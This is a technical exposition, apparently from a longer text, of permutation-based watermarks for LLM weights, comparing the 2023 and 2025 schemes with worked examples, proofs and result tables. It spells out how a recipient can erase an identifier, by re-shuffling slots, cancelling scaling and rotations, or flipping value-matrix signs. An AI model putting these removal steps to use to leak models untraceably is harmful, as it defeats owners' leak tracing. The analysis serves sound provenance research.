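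The experiments use $k = 8$, so each slot has a list of 256 orders and holds a one-byte chunk. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, each with one slot for its heads and one for its neurons, so the identifier is 64 bytes long. If Bob's identifier starts with the bytes 17 and 203, Alice puts the first layer's heads in order number 17 on their list and its neurons in order number 203 on theirs. She rearranges the neighbouring matrices to match and goes on to the second layer. The residual stream could hold another chunk, but Fernandez and colleagues do not reorder it in these experiments.

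Sixty-four bytes allow about $10^{154}$ different identifiers, far more than any owner has recipients. The surplus lets Alice hand out identifiers that have almost nothing in common. Two identifiers chosen at random match in an average of only 0.25 of their 64 bytes, so she can tell them apart even when she misreads many bytes.

### Reading it back

Let $W$ be one of Alice's original matrices and $W'$ the same matrix in the leaked copy. For each order $\pi_b$ in the slot's list, she rearranges her original into $W_{\pi_b}$ and adds up the squared differences between it and $W'$. The byte she reads is the number of the order with the smallest total:

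$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \lVert W' - W_{\pi_b}\rVert^2 .$$

The small block from the first section, with input weights $(1,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$, can illustrate this. Suppose the codebook has four orders, enough for two bits, and a leaked, slightly retrained copy contains neurons with weights $(0.1, 0.9)$, $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.9, -1.1)$, in that order.

| Bits | Order of the neurons | Squared difference |
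|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 2, 3 | 8.05 |
| 01 | 2, 3, 1 | 7.45 |
| 10 | 3, 1, 2 | 0.05 |
| 11 | 2, 1, 3 | 9.65 |

Alice reads 10. Five of the six weights have changed, but the right order still fits far better than the others.

In a real model the gap is much more dependable, because so many weights contribute to it. Expanding the square gives

$$\lVert W' - W_{\pi}\rVert^2 = \lVert W'\rVert^2 + \lVert W\rVert^2 - 2\langle W', W_{\pi}\rangle ,$$

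where the last term multiplies each weight in $W'$ by the weight in the same place in $W_\pi$ and adds up the products. The other two terms don't depend on the order. With the right order, every weight is multiplied by its own earlier value, so the products are mostly positive and add up. With a wrong order nearly every neuron is out of place (a random order leaves one neuron in its old place on average, however many there are), and the products largely cancel. The advantage of the right order therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights compared, whereas the disturbance from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. The input matrix of one feed-forward block has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or 45 million weights.

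Comparing all the weights 256 times is slow, so Fernandez and colleagues also tried using only 100 rows of each matrix. This makes reading the identifier roughly a hundred times faster. But for a matrix with 4,096 rows, it leaves out about 98% of the weights, which by the square-root rule shrinks the margin over noise by a factor of about 6.4.

To read a copy and name its recipient, Alice needs:

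- her original weights, about 13 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B at 16 bits per weight;
- the codebook, about 180 megabytes for the neuron orders if she stores them in full, or just a secret random seed if she generates them again when needed;
- the list of identifiers she has issued, and to whom;
- the suspect weights.

The original has to stay private, because a recipient who had it could leak that unmarked file instead of attacking the mark.

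The reading rule always returns a byte, even when none of the 256 orders fits. Alice might notice that the smallest difference in some slot is suspiciously large, but the scheme doesn't use this. A tampered slot produces a wrong byte, and she doesn't know which bytes are wrong.

### Deciding whose copy it is

Alice compares the 64 bytes she has read with every identifier on her list. For each identifier, she counts the wrong chunks, $s$, and accepts the match if $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$. A higher $\tau$ allows more errors but increases the risk of accusing somebody by accident.

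Suppose the suspect model has nothing to do with any recipient. Each chunk she reads then agrees with a given identifier with probability $1/2^k$, and the number of agreements follows a binomial distribution. The probability of at most $s$ errors in $m$ chunks is

$$p_1(s) = \sum_{j=m-s}^{m} \binom{m}{j}\left(\frac{1}{2^k}\right)^{j}\left(1-\frac{1}{2^k}\right)^{m-j} = \mathcal{I}_{1/2^k}(m-s,\; s+1),$$

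where $\mathcal{I}$ is the regularised incomplete beta function, a standard shorthand for sums of this kind. Alice checks $N$ identifiers, so an accidental match has $N$ chances to occur. The probability that at least one identifier matches this well is the p-value that Fernandez and colleagues use:

$$p(s) = 1 - \big(1 - p_1(s)\big)^N .$$

A badly damaged reading might have only 8 correct bytes out of 64, so $s = 56$. There are about 4.4 billion ways to choose which 8 bytes agree. Each has probability $256^{-8}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-20}$, multiplied by $(255/256)^{56} \approx 0.80$ for the 56 bytes that disagree. The product is about $1.9 \times 10^{-10}$, and adding the chance of more than 8 agreements gives $2.0 \times 10^{-10}$ for one candidate. For 100 candidates, the probability is about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, in line with the $10^{-8}$ that Fernandez and colleagues quote for this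 example.

The formula also gives Alice a way to choose the threshold. If she has 100 recipients and accepts a one-in-a-million risk of an accidental match, 7 correct bytes are enough. With a million recipients she needs 10. When half of the bytes are right, the p-value for 100 candidates is about $10^{-57}$. (Fernandez and colleagues say below $10^{-60}$, which is slightly too low for exactly half, though it makes no practical difference.)

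The p-value measures how likely a match is to arise by coincidence. It doesn't measure how likely the mark is to survive deliberate removal, and it can mislead Alice if someone changes the order on purpose. Suppose she numbers 100 recipients from 0 to 99 and writes each number as a 64-byte integer. Sixty-three of the bytes are then zero for everybody, and only the byte in the last slot differs between recipients. If Bob shuffles that slot, Alice reads a more or less arbitrary byte there. In about 39% of cases that byte is another recipient's number, so all 64 bytes match an innocent person.

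Luan and colleagues warn about this kind of forgery and say that the 2023 scheme uses simple integer sequences as identifiers. Drawing the identifiers at random would prevent this particular accident. They also object to thresholds because the nearest identifier may not be unique if the owner hasn't spaced the identifiers carefully. They later replaced this matching step with an error-correcting code.

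### What the mark does to the model's output

Fernandez and colleagues compared 100 marked copies of LLaMA-7B with the original on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. The most likely token in the marked models differed from the original's at 0.20% of positions. These differences come from rounding, as the first section explained.

Later measurements suggest the figure depends on the model and the number format. When Luan and colleagues reran the 2023 scheme, reordering changed 0.16% of predictions in Llama 2 7B but 7.67% in Gemma-7B. Even in Gemma, perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose by only 0.002 from 8.934, so most of the changed predictions must have been cases where the model rated two tokens almost equally likely.

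In *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, Wood and Stringer (2026) shuffled the residual stream and the feed-forward neurons. This changed about 1.3% of top predictions in TinyLlama and Mistral 7B, and 2.9% in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. They ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds more coarsely than float16, which may account for part of the gap. The difference disappeared as they raised the precision of the arithmetic. In TinyLlama, it was also smaller than the change from storing the weights at 8 bits, which most users accept.

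### What survives ordinary use

A recipient uninterested in the watermark may still alter the weights. Fernandez and colleagues tested four such changes and measured byte accuracy, the share of the 64 bytes that Alice reads correctly. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the weights. They quantised the weights to 3 bits, rounding each to the nearest of eight evenly spaced values between the smallest weight and the largest. They also tested pruning, which set the smallest 50% of weights to zero, and fine-tuning on instructions for three passes through the data.

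The table also covers two other marks that Fernandez and colleagues tested, which change the weights' values instead of their order. One rotates the coordinate pairs of queries and keys, which rotary encoding permits. The other multiplies the normalisation gains by factors between 0.1 and 10 and divides the next matrices to compensate. For both, Alice again picks one of 256 prepared versions for each slot. The percentages are for the 100-row shortcut, with full-matrix results in brackets where the paper gives them.

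| Mark | Predictions changed | Noise | 3-bit quantisation | 50% pruning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of heads and neurons | 0.20% | 51.4% (99.6%) | 72.0% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Query–key rotations | 0.18% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scaling | 0.24% | 100% | 98.1% (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| All three | 1.77% | 60.8% (99.8%) | 70.0% (99.4%) | 100% | 100% |

Nearly all the errors come from the shortcut of using only 100 rows instead of the full matrices. With full matrices, Alice reads the order almost perfectly even after noise and 3-bit quantisation. With 100 rows, she reads only about half of the bytes correctly after noise, though by the test above that is still easily enough to identify the recipient. Luan and colleagues give an error rate of up to 30% for the shortcut, which fits the quantisation result but is too low for the noise result.

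The noise and quantisation tests are harsh. Rounding to eight evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest weights leaves most of those values for a few unusually large weights, and people who compress models for use choose the values more carefully. Fernandez and colleagues don't report how well the models worked after any of these changes, so some of the marks may have survived in models that were no longer useful.

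Fine-tuning is the change a leaked model is most likely to undergo, but there is little evidence about how well the mark survives it. Fernandez and colleagues fine-tuned only one marked model, whereas their other results are averages over 100. The fine-tuned model's order was intact in all 64 slots. This is expected, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights slightly and doesn't tend to make neurons swap places, but a single run can't show how much training the mark withstands.

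In this table the two value-changing marks did at least as well as the order in every test, although Luan and colleagues argue that scaling factors and other continuous quantities are more sensitive to small disturbances than an order. This is probably because Alice only has to decide which of 256 known versions fits best, as she does with the orders, and doesn't have to measure a scaling factor or an angle precisely.

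Using all three marks gives an identifier of 160 bytes: 64 from the order, 32 from the rotations and 64 from scaling. Alice reads one kind of mark at a time and undoes it before reading the next. The combination changed 1.77% of predictions, nearly three times the sum of the figures for each mark alone. Luan and colleagues found that the same combination changed only 0.17% in Llama 2 7B, so combining marks doesn't necessarily change more predictions than using them separately.

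### Time and storage

Marking a copy means rewriting the file once in a different order. Fernandez and colleagues timed this on two processor cores without a GPU. The reading times below are for the 100-row shortcut.

| Model size (parameters) | Layers | Marking | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 32 | 3.5 s | 9.2 s |
| 13 billion | 40 | 7.0 s | 14.1 s |
| 30 billion | 60 | 19.3 s | 31.7 s |
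| 70 billion | 80 | 37.1 s | 56.3 s |

The other marks take comparable amounts of time. For the largest model, scaling took 17.5 seconds to write and 110 to read, while the rotations took 106 seconds to write and 21.5 to read. For an owner with many recipients, this is much faster than Uchida and colleagues' proposal, which required fine-tuning a separate copy for each recipient.

Reading the order from full matrices takes about 20 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model. Luan and colleagues needed about seven minutes for Llama 2 7B, on a machine with 25 processor cores and a GPU. Either time would be acceptable for an occasional investigation.

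The codebook search limits how much each slot can store, because every additional bit per slot doubles the number of orders that Alice has to try. Going from one byte per slot to two would double the length of the identifier, but reading it would take 256 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of 20 minutes. A codebook stored in full would grow from 180 megabytes to 46 gigabytes. Luan and colleagues avoid the search by matching the neurons to their originals directly.

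### Why a second shuffle erases the recipient

Bob can reorder the heads and neurons in his copy as easily as Alice did. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that, because reordering doesn't harm the model, a recipient who knows the method can use it to remove the mark. Alice could still tell that the model was an unauthorised copy of hers, but not who leaked it.

The loss is complete, and the proof is short. Let $\pi$ be the order that Alice chose for one slot with $n$ items. Bob picks an order $\sigma$ uniformly at random, without knowing $\pi$, and applies it on top, so the leaked copy has the order $\sigma\circ\pi$. For any possible result $\rho$,

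$$\Pr(\sigma\circ\pi = \rho \mid \pi) = \Pr(\sigma = \rho\circ\pi^{-1}) = \frac{1}{n!},$$

because exactly one shuffle turns $\pi$ into $\rho$, and Bob is as likely to pick that one as any other. The answer doesn't depend on $\pi$. With three neurons, each of the six orders appears in the leaked copy with probability $1/6$, whether Alice gave Bob the order 3, 1, 2 or the order 2, 3, 1.

If Bob shuffles every slot independently, the same holds for all of them together. The leaked file then consists of the original weights in an arrangement that was equally likely to come from any recipient, so it contains no information about whose copy it was. A larger codebook, a better detector or an error-correcting code won't help. Under grouped-query attention, Bob can use only the orders that keep each query head with its key head. The proof still works, with the number of allowed orders in place of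 $n!$, because combining two allowed orders gives another allowed order.

Bob can also remove the identifier without any randomness, by sorting the neurons and heads by the size of their weights. Every recipient's copy of the same model then becomes the same file (barring ties), so nobody can tell from the file which copy he started with.

An owner may still be able to identify Bob if he tries to erase his identifier with derangements, which are permutations that leave no item in its original place. Wood and Stringer recommend derangements as a defence against malicious code hidden in a model's weights, since hidden data might survive where a few items stay put. But if Bob deranges every slot, the leaked copy disagrees with the copy he received at every position. Another recipient's randomly ordered copy would agree with the leaked copy somewhere, by coincidence, in about 63% of slots, so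 the chance that it disagrees everywhere in all 64 slots is about $e^{-64}$, or $2 \times 10^{-28}$. An owner who suspects a derangement and recovers the full orders by matching neurons one by one can therefore identify Bob as the one recipient whose copy never agrees with the leaked one. A uniform shuffle leaves no such trace because it sometimes leaves items where they were.

A partial shuffle also fails. If Bob reorders 56 of LLaMA-7B's 64 slots but misses the other 8, Alice can still identify him with the p-value of about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ worked out above. But a program that can reorder one layer can reorder all of them, and Alice's insertion took only 3.5 seconds for a model of this size.

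In his thesis, Fernandez defends watermarks for images, audio and text by arguing that removing one always damages the content, and that a watermark only needs to "keep honest people honest", a phrase he borrows from Hollywood. The first argument doesn't apply to a watermark stored in the order of neurons, because reordering them removes it without making the model any worse. The second applies to some extent, because somebody who fine-tunes a model, compresses it and passes it on without thinking about watermarks will leave the order in place.

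### Combining symmetries

Fernandez and colleagues suggest using several symmetries at once, so that the mark survives as long as Bob fails to scramble at least one of them. If Alice marks both the heads and the neurons, and Bob shuffles only the neurons, she can still read the 32 bytes stored in the order of the heads, which is far more than she needs.

Wood and Stringer hid data in TinyLlama's embedding matrix and then applied an earlier defence that shuffles heads and neurons but not the residual stream. The data survived in every trial, but never when they reordered the residual stream as well. They point out that information stored in an order disappears only if someone shuffles along the same dimension, so reordering the residual stream does not affect a mark in the order of the neurons.

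Adding more kinds of mark doesn't protect the identifier if Bob overwrites every kind. He can rotate every query–key pair by a random angle, which hides Alice's angle just as a random shuffle hides her order. To remove the scaling mark, he can multiply each normalisation gain into the matrices that follow and set the gain to 1. Alice's factor $\alpha$ in the gain then cancels her $1/\alpha$ in the matrix, apart from rounding. Which symmetries exist depends on the architecture, but Bob has the whole model and can work them out. Writing all three kinds of mark into the 7-billion-parameter model took Alice less than 14 seconds in total, and overwriting them should take Bob about as long.

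## Adding error-correcting codes and a faster detector

The 2023 scheme has two other weaknesses besides re-permutation. Alice can't tell which of the bytes she reads are wrong, and every extra bit per slot doubles her search time. Luan and colleagues addressed both in a scheme published in *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies* in 2025. They protect the identifier with an error-correcting code, so Alice can recover it from a partly damaged copy, and they work out each slot's order directly instead of searching a codebook.

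To mark a copy, Alice

1. writes the recipient's identifier as $k$ symbols;
2. extends these to a codeword of $n$ symbols, one for each slot;
3. turns each symbol into an order and rearranges the slot's weights to match.

To read the watermark in a leaked copy, she compares its weights with her original to recover the order of each slot, turns the orders back into symbols, and decodes them. A Llama-type model has two slots per layer plus one for the residual stream, so Llama 3.2-3B, with 28 layers, has 57.

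### The codeword

A symbol is a number from 0 to $q-1$. Alice adds and multiplies symbols in a finite field, a number system in which the results stay in that range and she can divide by anything except zero. She uses the identifier's $k$ symbols as the coefficients of a polynomial,

$$f(x) = m_0 + m_1x + \dots + m_{k-1}x^{k-1},$$

and gives slot $i$ the symbol $c_i = v_i f(e_i)$. The points $e_i$ are all different, the factors $v_i$ are not zero, and Alice keeps both secret. This is a generalised Reed–Solomon code.

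Take $q = 7$, so that arithmetic is modulo 7, with $k = 2$, $n = 5$, the points 1 to 5, and all factors equal to 1. The identifier $(3, 2)$ gives $f(x) = 3 + 2x$ and the codeword 5, 0, 2, 4, 6. Suppose Alice loses the first three symbols and knows she has lost them. She still has $f(4) = 4$ and $f(5) = 6$, and only one line passes through both points, so she recovers $3 + 2x$.

A wrong symbol at an unknown position does more harm. If she reads 5, 0, 1, 4, 6, the line $3+2x$ agrees with four of the five symbols. Any other line shares at most one point with it, so that line can agree with at most one of those four symbols and the wrong one, or two in total. With two wrong symbols, the true line agrees with three, but another line could also agree with three, so she couldn't be sure which was right.

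In general, two different polynomials of degree below $k$ agree in at most $k-1$ points, so two codewords differ in at least $n-k+1$ places. If Alice loses $S$ symbols at known positions, at least $n-k+1-S$ of these differences remain. The $E$ wrong symbols must number fewer than half of that, or another codeword could fit as well as the true one. This gives the rule

$$2E + S \le n-k .$$

Beyond this limit, decoding either fails or returns the wrong identifier. An error counts twice as much toward the limit as an erasure, so Alice can tolerate up to twice as many altered slots if she can tell which ones they are.

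### Turning symbols into orders

Alice can usually spot a changed slot because she uses only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. If she finds an order outside her codebook, she knows the slot has changed and treats it as an erasure.

Alice starts with the derangements, which are the orders that leave no item in its original place. There are $!d$ derangements of $d$ items, where $!d$ is the nearest whole number to $d!/e$, or about 37% of all orders. Luan and colleagues chose derangements because recipients who compare their copies might otherwise notice items that never move. Alice numbers the derangements and uses only those whose number is a multiple of $\alpha = \lfloor\, !d/q \rfloor$, so symbol $s$ becomes derangement number $\alpha s$.

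Four neurons have nine derangements: 2143, 2341, 2413, 3142, 3412, 3421, 4123, 4312 and 4321. If we number them from 0 to 8 and take $q = 4$, then $\alpha = 2$, and the symbols 0 to 3 become 2143, 2413, 3412 and 4123. When Alice finds 3412, she reads the symbol 2. She records an erasure if she finds 3421, which is number 5 and has no symbol assigned to it, or 1342, which is not a derangement because it leaves the first neuron in place.

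A uniformly random shuffle looks valid with probability $4/24$. For $d$ items with $q$ valid orders, the probability is $q/d!$. This is effectively zero for thousands of neurons, but a layer has only a few attention heads, so a random order of the heads is more likely to look valid.

Llama 3.2-3B uses grouped-query attention, with eight key heads each shared by three query heads, so Alice needs a derangement of the eight groups and another of the three query heads in each group. Eight groups have 14,833 derangements and three heads have 2, so there are $14{,}833 \times 2^8 = 3{,}797{,}248$ combinations.

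The scheme uses remainders to turn a symbol into one of these combinations. The largest primes below $2^8$ and 14,833 are 251 and 14,831, and their product is 3,722,581. For $q = 256$, Alice multiplies the symbol by $\lfloor 3{,}722{,}581/256 \rfloor = 14{,}541$, so symbol 100 becomes 1,454,100. Dividing this by 251 leaves a remainder of 57, or 00111001 in binary, and each binary digit selects one of the two derangements for one group's query heads. Dividing it by 14,831 leaves 662, which selects the derangement of the groups. By the Chinese remainder theorem, only one number below 3,722,581 has both remainders, so Alice can recover 1,454,100 and divide it by 14,541 to get 100. If the division isn't exact, she records an erasure.

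### Choosing the code

A larger $q$ fits more information into each symbol, so the identifier needs fewer of them and the code can tolerate more damage. But it also makes more orders valid, so Alice misses more changes. She chooses the number of identifiers $N$ that she needs and the largest acceptable probability $m_p$ of missing a change, and then makes $n-k$ as large as possible, subject to

$$q^k \ge N, \qquad \frac{q}{\min_i |R_i|} \le m_p .$$

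Here $|R_i|$ is the number of permitted derangements in slot $i$, and $q$ must be a power of two.

Luan and colleagues set $N = 10^7$ and $m_p = 0.0001$. In Llama 3.2-3B the smallest slots are the attention heads, with 3,797,248 permitted derangements, so $q$ can be at most 379. The largest power of two below that is $2^8 = 256$. Two symbols would give only 65,536 identifiers, while three give 16.8 million, so $k = 3$. Alice can still identify the recipient after losing $57 - 3 = 54$ slots if she knows which ones were lost.

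Llama 3.2-1B also has eight key heads, but four query heads share each of them. Four heads have nine derangements, so a head slot has $14{,}833 \times 9^8$ permitted combinations, about 639 billion. That allows $q = 2^{24}$, so a single symbol provides enough identifiers. With $n = 33$ and $k = 1$, one intact slot is enough to recover the identifier.

When $k = 1$, the polynomial is a constant, so every slot holds the same symbol multiplied by its own factor $v_i$. The Reed–Solomon code then amounts to storing the identifier 33 times. The code also amounts to repetition for five of the six models in the main tests, all except Llama 3.2-3B.

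The bound on missed changes is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every altered order is still a permitted derangement. Each head slot has $8! \times 6^8$ (about 68 billion) orders that keep Llama 3.2-3B working, and only 256 of them are valid. If Bob instead chooses uniformly among all the working orders, Alice would miss about four changes in a billion.

Luan and colleagues also simulated less uniform attacks, with 100 million trials for each setting. Alice detected every swap of two items. She missed random cycles and derangements more often than uniform shuffles. This makes sense for groups of three, where the only derangements are the two cyclic shifts. Following one shift with another random shift gives a derangement half the time, while following it with a uniform shuffle gives one at most a third of the time. All the estimated probabilities of a miss were below 0.0001.

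### Matching columns instead of searching

With $2^{24}$ valid orders in a slot, Alice can't try them all as she did in the 2023 scheme. Instead, she matches each column $W'_i$ of the suspect matrix with one column of her original $W$, choosing the matches with the lowest total distance:

$$\pi = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lVert W'_i - W_{\sigma(i)} \rVert .$$

This is a linear assignment problem, which efficient algorithms can solve. Suppose the original columns are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and a leaked copy contains $(0.9, 1.1)$, $(1.1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.9)$. The distances between the original and leaked columns are as follows.

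| Observed column | To $(1,0)$ | To $(0,1)$ | To $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.9, 1.1)$ | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| $(1.1, 0)$ | 0.10 | 1.49 | 1.00 |
| $(0, 0.9)$ | 1.35 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The cheapest matching pairs the observed columns with originals 3, 1 and 2, at a total of 0.34. The next cheapest costs 2.01.

Luan and colleagues prove that the method finds the right order if the smallest distance between two original columns is more than twice the largest noise in any column:

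$$\min_{i\ne j}\lVert W_i - W_j\rVert > 2\max_i \lVert \epsilon_i\rVert .$$

In the example, the closest originals are 1 apart and the largest noise is 0.14, so the condition holds. The proof uses the triangle inequality. A column that has moved by $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$ is $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$ away from its own original. Its distance from any other original is at least the distance between the two originals minus $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$, and the condition ensures that this is greater than $\lVert\epsilon\rVert$. The column is therefore closer to its own original than to any other.

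By the same argument, Alice could match each column with its nearest original under this condition. Linear assignment helps when there is more noise. Suppose two columns of one number each, 0 and 1, become 0.6 and 1.3. Both are now closer to 1 than to 0, but linear assignment still matches them correctly because the total distance is $0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9$ for the right assignment and $0.4 + 1.3 = 1.7$ for the swapped one.

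The condition is easy to meet in a large model. Two unrelated columns with thousands of weights are nearly perpendicular, so if both have length $r$, they are about $1.41r$ apart. The noise in a column could then reach about 70% of the column's length. Near-duplicate neurons tolerate less noise. If Alice mixes up just two of 8,192 neurons, the resulting order is almost certainly outside her codebook and she loses the slot. A few such mistakes don't affect the 2023 search, because it picks the known order that fits best overall.

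For each possible match between attention heads, Alice sums the distances over all the columns in the head. She first reads the residual stream's order and undoes it, and can then read all the other slots in parallel.

This table compares the average times in seconds for marking and reading a copy by reordering alone. Luan and colleagues measured the 2023 scheme's times themselves, on the same machine.

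| Model | Marking, 2023 | Marking, 2025 | Reading, 2023 | Reading, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.6 | 4.0 | 423.1 | 33.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.6 | 7.6 | 705.3 | 228.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.1 | 16.1 | 828.1 | 129.2 |

Reading is 3 to 12 times faster. The gain is smallest for Gemma, because the machine ran out of memory and had to process the slots one at a time. The speed probably comes from computing all the distances as one large matrix product, which suits a GPU, and from the assignment being easy to solve when nearly every column has a clear match. Luan and colleagues credit their algorithm's better time complexity, but that can't explain these figures. For a matrix with $s$ rows and $d$ columns, their method takes on the order of $d^3 + sd^2$ steps, while trying $D$ orders takes $Dsd$. With 4,096 rows, 11,008 neurons and 256 orders, that is roughly 1.8 trillion steps against 12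 billion.

More importantly, detection time doesn't depend on the size of the codebook, so Alice can use 16.8 million orders per slot as easily as 256. The 2023 scheme's 100-row shortcut is still faster, but it misreads many slots after heavy noise.

### Cancelling scaling

Bob can also try to hide the order without changing it, by rescaling the normalisation gains and then rescaling the rows of the next matrix to compensate. The columns then no longer resemble Alice's.

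Putting the three original columns above in the order 3, 1, 2 gives a matrix with rows $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,0,1)$. If Bob multiplies the first row by 10 and the second by 0.1, they become $(10,10,0)$ and $(0.1,0,0.1)$. The right matching still wins, but its lead over the runner-up falls from 2 to about 0.01, so a little noise would reverse it. To prevent this, Alice divides every row by its length, in both Bob's matrix and her original. Bob's rows become $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ and $(0.71, 0, 0.71)$, the same as they would have been without his scaling. Reordering the columns doesn't change a row's length, so she can do this before she knows the order.

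Bob can also disguise the query and key matrices by multiplying them by paired invertible matrices. Luan and colleagues get around this by reading the order of the heads from the value matrix, which this multiplication doesn't affect. Under grouped-query attention, though, the value matrix contains only the order of the groups. The order of the query heads within a group appears only in the query and output matrices, so the detector also has to use the output matrix. The paper leaves out this step.

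They applied both disguises together, ten times to each slot in every model, with scaling factors between 0.1 and 10 and random rotations of the query–key pairs. The detector identified every order correctly.

### Tests on six models

Adding the error-correcting code does not noticeably affect the models. Luan and colleagues measured perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and counted how often the most likely next token changed.

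| Model | Slots | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 33 | 9.194 | 9.195 | 1.45% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 57 | 7.449 | 7.449 | 1.15% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65 | 9.937 | 9.937 | 0.13% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 65 | 6.151 | 6.151 | 1.17% |
| Gemma-7B | 57 | 8.934 | 8.935 | 7.68% |
| Ministral-8B | 73 | 13.102 | 13.102 | 1.09% |

For Llama 2 7B and Gemma-7B, the changed predictions are within 0.03 percentage points of what the same team measured for the 2023 reordering.

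They then altered each marked model in thirteen ways: quantisation to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits, two pruning methods that each removed 50% or 70% of the weights, and fine-tuning on 1, 5, 10, 50 and 100 million tokens. The detector read every slot correctly in 77 of the 78 altered models and got one slot wrong in the other, which had been fine-tuned on 100 million tokens. The paper's text gives that model as Llama 3.1-8B, but the table lists the error under Llama 3.2-1B. The detector flagged the slot as an erasure, and the error-correcting code can recover from far more than one lost slot in either model.

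These results are stronger than the fine-tuning evidence for the 2023 scheme, which came from a single model. But the heaviest training went far beyond what anyone would do to a model they wanted to use. WikiText-2 has only about two million words, so 100 million tokens means dozens of passes through the same text. By then, the Llama 3.2-1B model's perplexity had risen from 8.49 to 1,667, and its score on HellaSwag, a four-option multiple-choice test, had dropped from 53.6% to 25.7%, about chance. All the fine-tuning used LoRA, a low-compute method that adds a small learned correction to each weight matrix. The tests don't cover training all the weights on billions of new tokens.

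### Two million removals that could not succeed

To test deliberate removal of the watermark, Luan and colleagues attacked Llama 3.2-1B and Llama 3.2-3B two million times each. They reordered $n-k$ randomly chosen slots each time, and Alice always recovered the identifier.

The rule $2E + S \le n-k$ already guarantees this if she detects all the changes. Each trial left $k$ slots untouched, one in the smaller model and three in the larger, and $k$ correct symbols are enough to determine the identifier. The trials are a good check on the software and on how reliably Alice detects changes, but not on what happens when Bob reorders everything. (For Llama 3.2-3B, the appendix gives 56 reordered slots instead of 54. That must be a slip, because one intact symbol can't determine an identifier of three.)

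Another two million trials on each model reordered all $n$ slots. Luan and colleagues present these as forgery attacks, in which Bob succeeds if Alice decodes somebody else's identifier. No forgery succeeded, but Alice never recovered the right identifier either, so all four million trials succeeded as removal attacks. The paper acknowledges that "a determined adversary can remove the watermarks by applying a large number of permutations".

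No error-correcting code can protect the identifier from a uniform reordering of every slot, which leaves no information about the recipient, as proved in the previous section. A code spreads the identifier over many slots so that it survives the loss of some of them. This helps against damage that misses a few slots, but Bob has no reason to miss any. Larger models only require Bob's program to process more layers, although Luan and colleagues argue that the additional slots make the mark harder to remove. Marking all 33 slots of Llama 3.2-1B took 1.4 seconds, and reordering them again is the same operation. Wood and Stringer found permutations that move every parameter in a language model.

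Protection against forgery is the more convincing result. In Llama 3.2-3B, random shuffling would have to produce valid orders in at least three slots at once, which practically never happens. Llama 3.2-1B is less safe because the decoder accepts a single slot that happens to look valid when the other 32 are erasures. A uniform shuffle has about a 6 in 100 million chance of causing this, so two million trials would produce about 0.1 forgeries on average. A forgery would cause harm only if the resulting identifier belonged to a real recipient. Alice could rule out nearly all such cases by requiring two slots to agree.

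It's less clear how much of this protection comes from the Reed–Solomon code. Once Alice can recover the full order of thousands of neurons, she could give every recipient a fresh random order in each slot, keep the random seeds, and compare the recovered orders with each recipient's. Two recipients would practically never share a neuron order, so one intact neuron slot would be enough to identify the recipient. With the code, Alice needs three intact slots in Llama 3.2-3B, because the small number of head orders limits $q$ even for slots with 8,192 neurons. The code does let her calculate the identifier directly from the weights, without comparing against every recipient, and guarantees that the answer is unique within the stated limit.

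### Disguising the value matrix

Luan and colleagues say their theoretical guarantee covers adaptive attacks based on function-preserving transformations. Their proofs and tests cover scaling the normalisation gains and changing the query–key matrices, but they didn't test other such transformations that Transformers allow.

One of them changes the value matrix, which the detector uses to read the order of the heads. Bob can multiply a head's value weights by an invertible matrix $N$ and cancel it with $N^{-1}$ in the output weights. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), which compares models to detect reuse, lists this among the attacks a detector must withstand.

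Even a change of sign is enough to mislead the matching. Suppose two heads have one value column each, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and Bob multiplies both columns and the matching output rows by $-1$. The columns become $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$. Each is now 2 away from its own original but only 1.41 from the other one, so linear assignment swaps the heads. In a real model, the correct match would likewise become the farthest one. Changing signs doesn't cause any rounding either, so the model's outputs stay the same.

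This alone wouldn't remove the identifier. In Llama 3.2-3B, Alice would lose the 28 head slots, almost always as erasures, and the code tolerates 54 erasures. She could still read the neurons and the residual stream.

The neurons have a similar weakness. In a gated feed-forward block, Bob can multiply a neuron's up column by any nonzero number and divide its down row by the same number. Normalising the rows doesn't cancel this, because Bob's change rescales columns. Alice should therefore match neurons by their gate columns, which Bob can't rescale in most current models. The paper doesn't specify whether its detector uses the gate or the up matrix.

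A possible repair for the heads is to compare the products $M_i = W_{V,i}W_{O,i}$ instead of the value matrices. Bob's $N$ and $N^{-1}$ cancel in the product, so the right match is cheap again. Under grouped-query attention, Alice would compute one product for each query head, using the value head that it shares, and would get the order within the groups as well. She doesn't have to build these large matrices, because the inner product that she needs to compare two heads is

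$$\langle M', M\rangle = \mathrm{tr}\big[(W_V'^{\top}W_V)(W_OW_O'^{\top})\big],$$

and the two matrices in brackets have only $d_k$ rows and columns, typically 128. Bob could choose an extreme $N$ so that rounding errors spoil the product, but the model depends on the same product and would suffer too. Luan and colleagues didn't test this repair, so its accuracy on marked models is unknown.

### Rotating the residual stream

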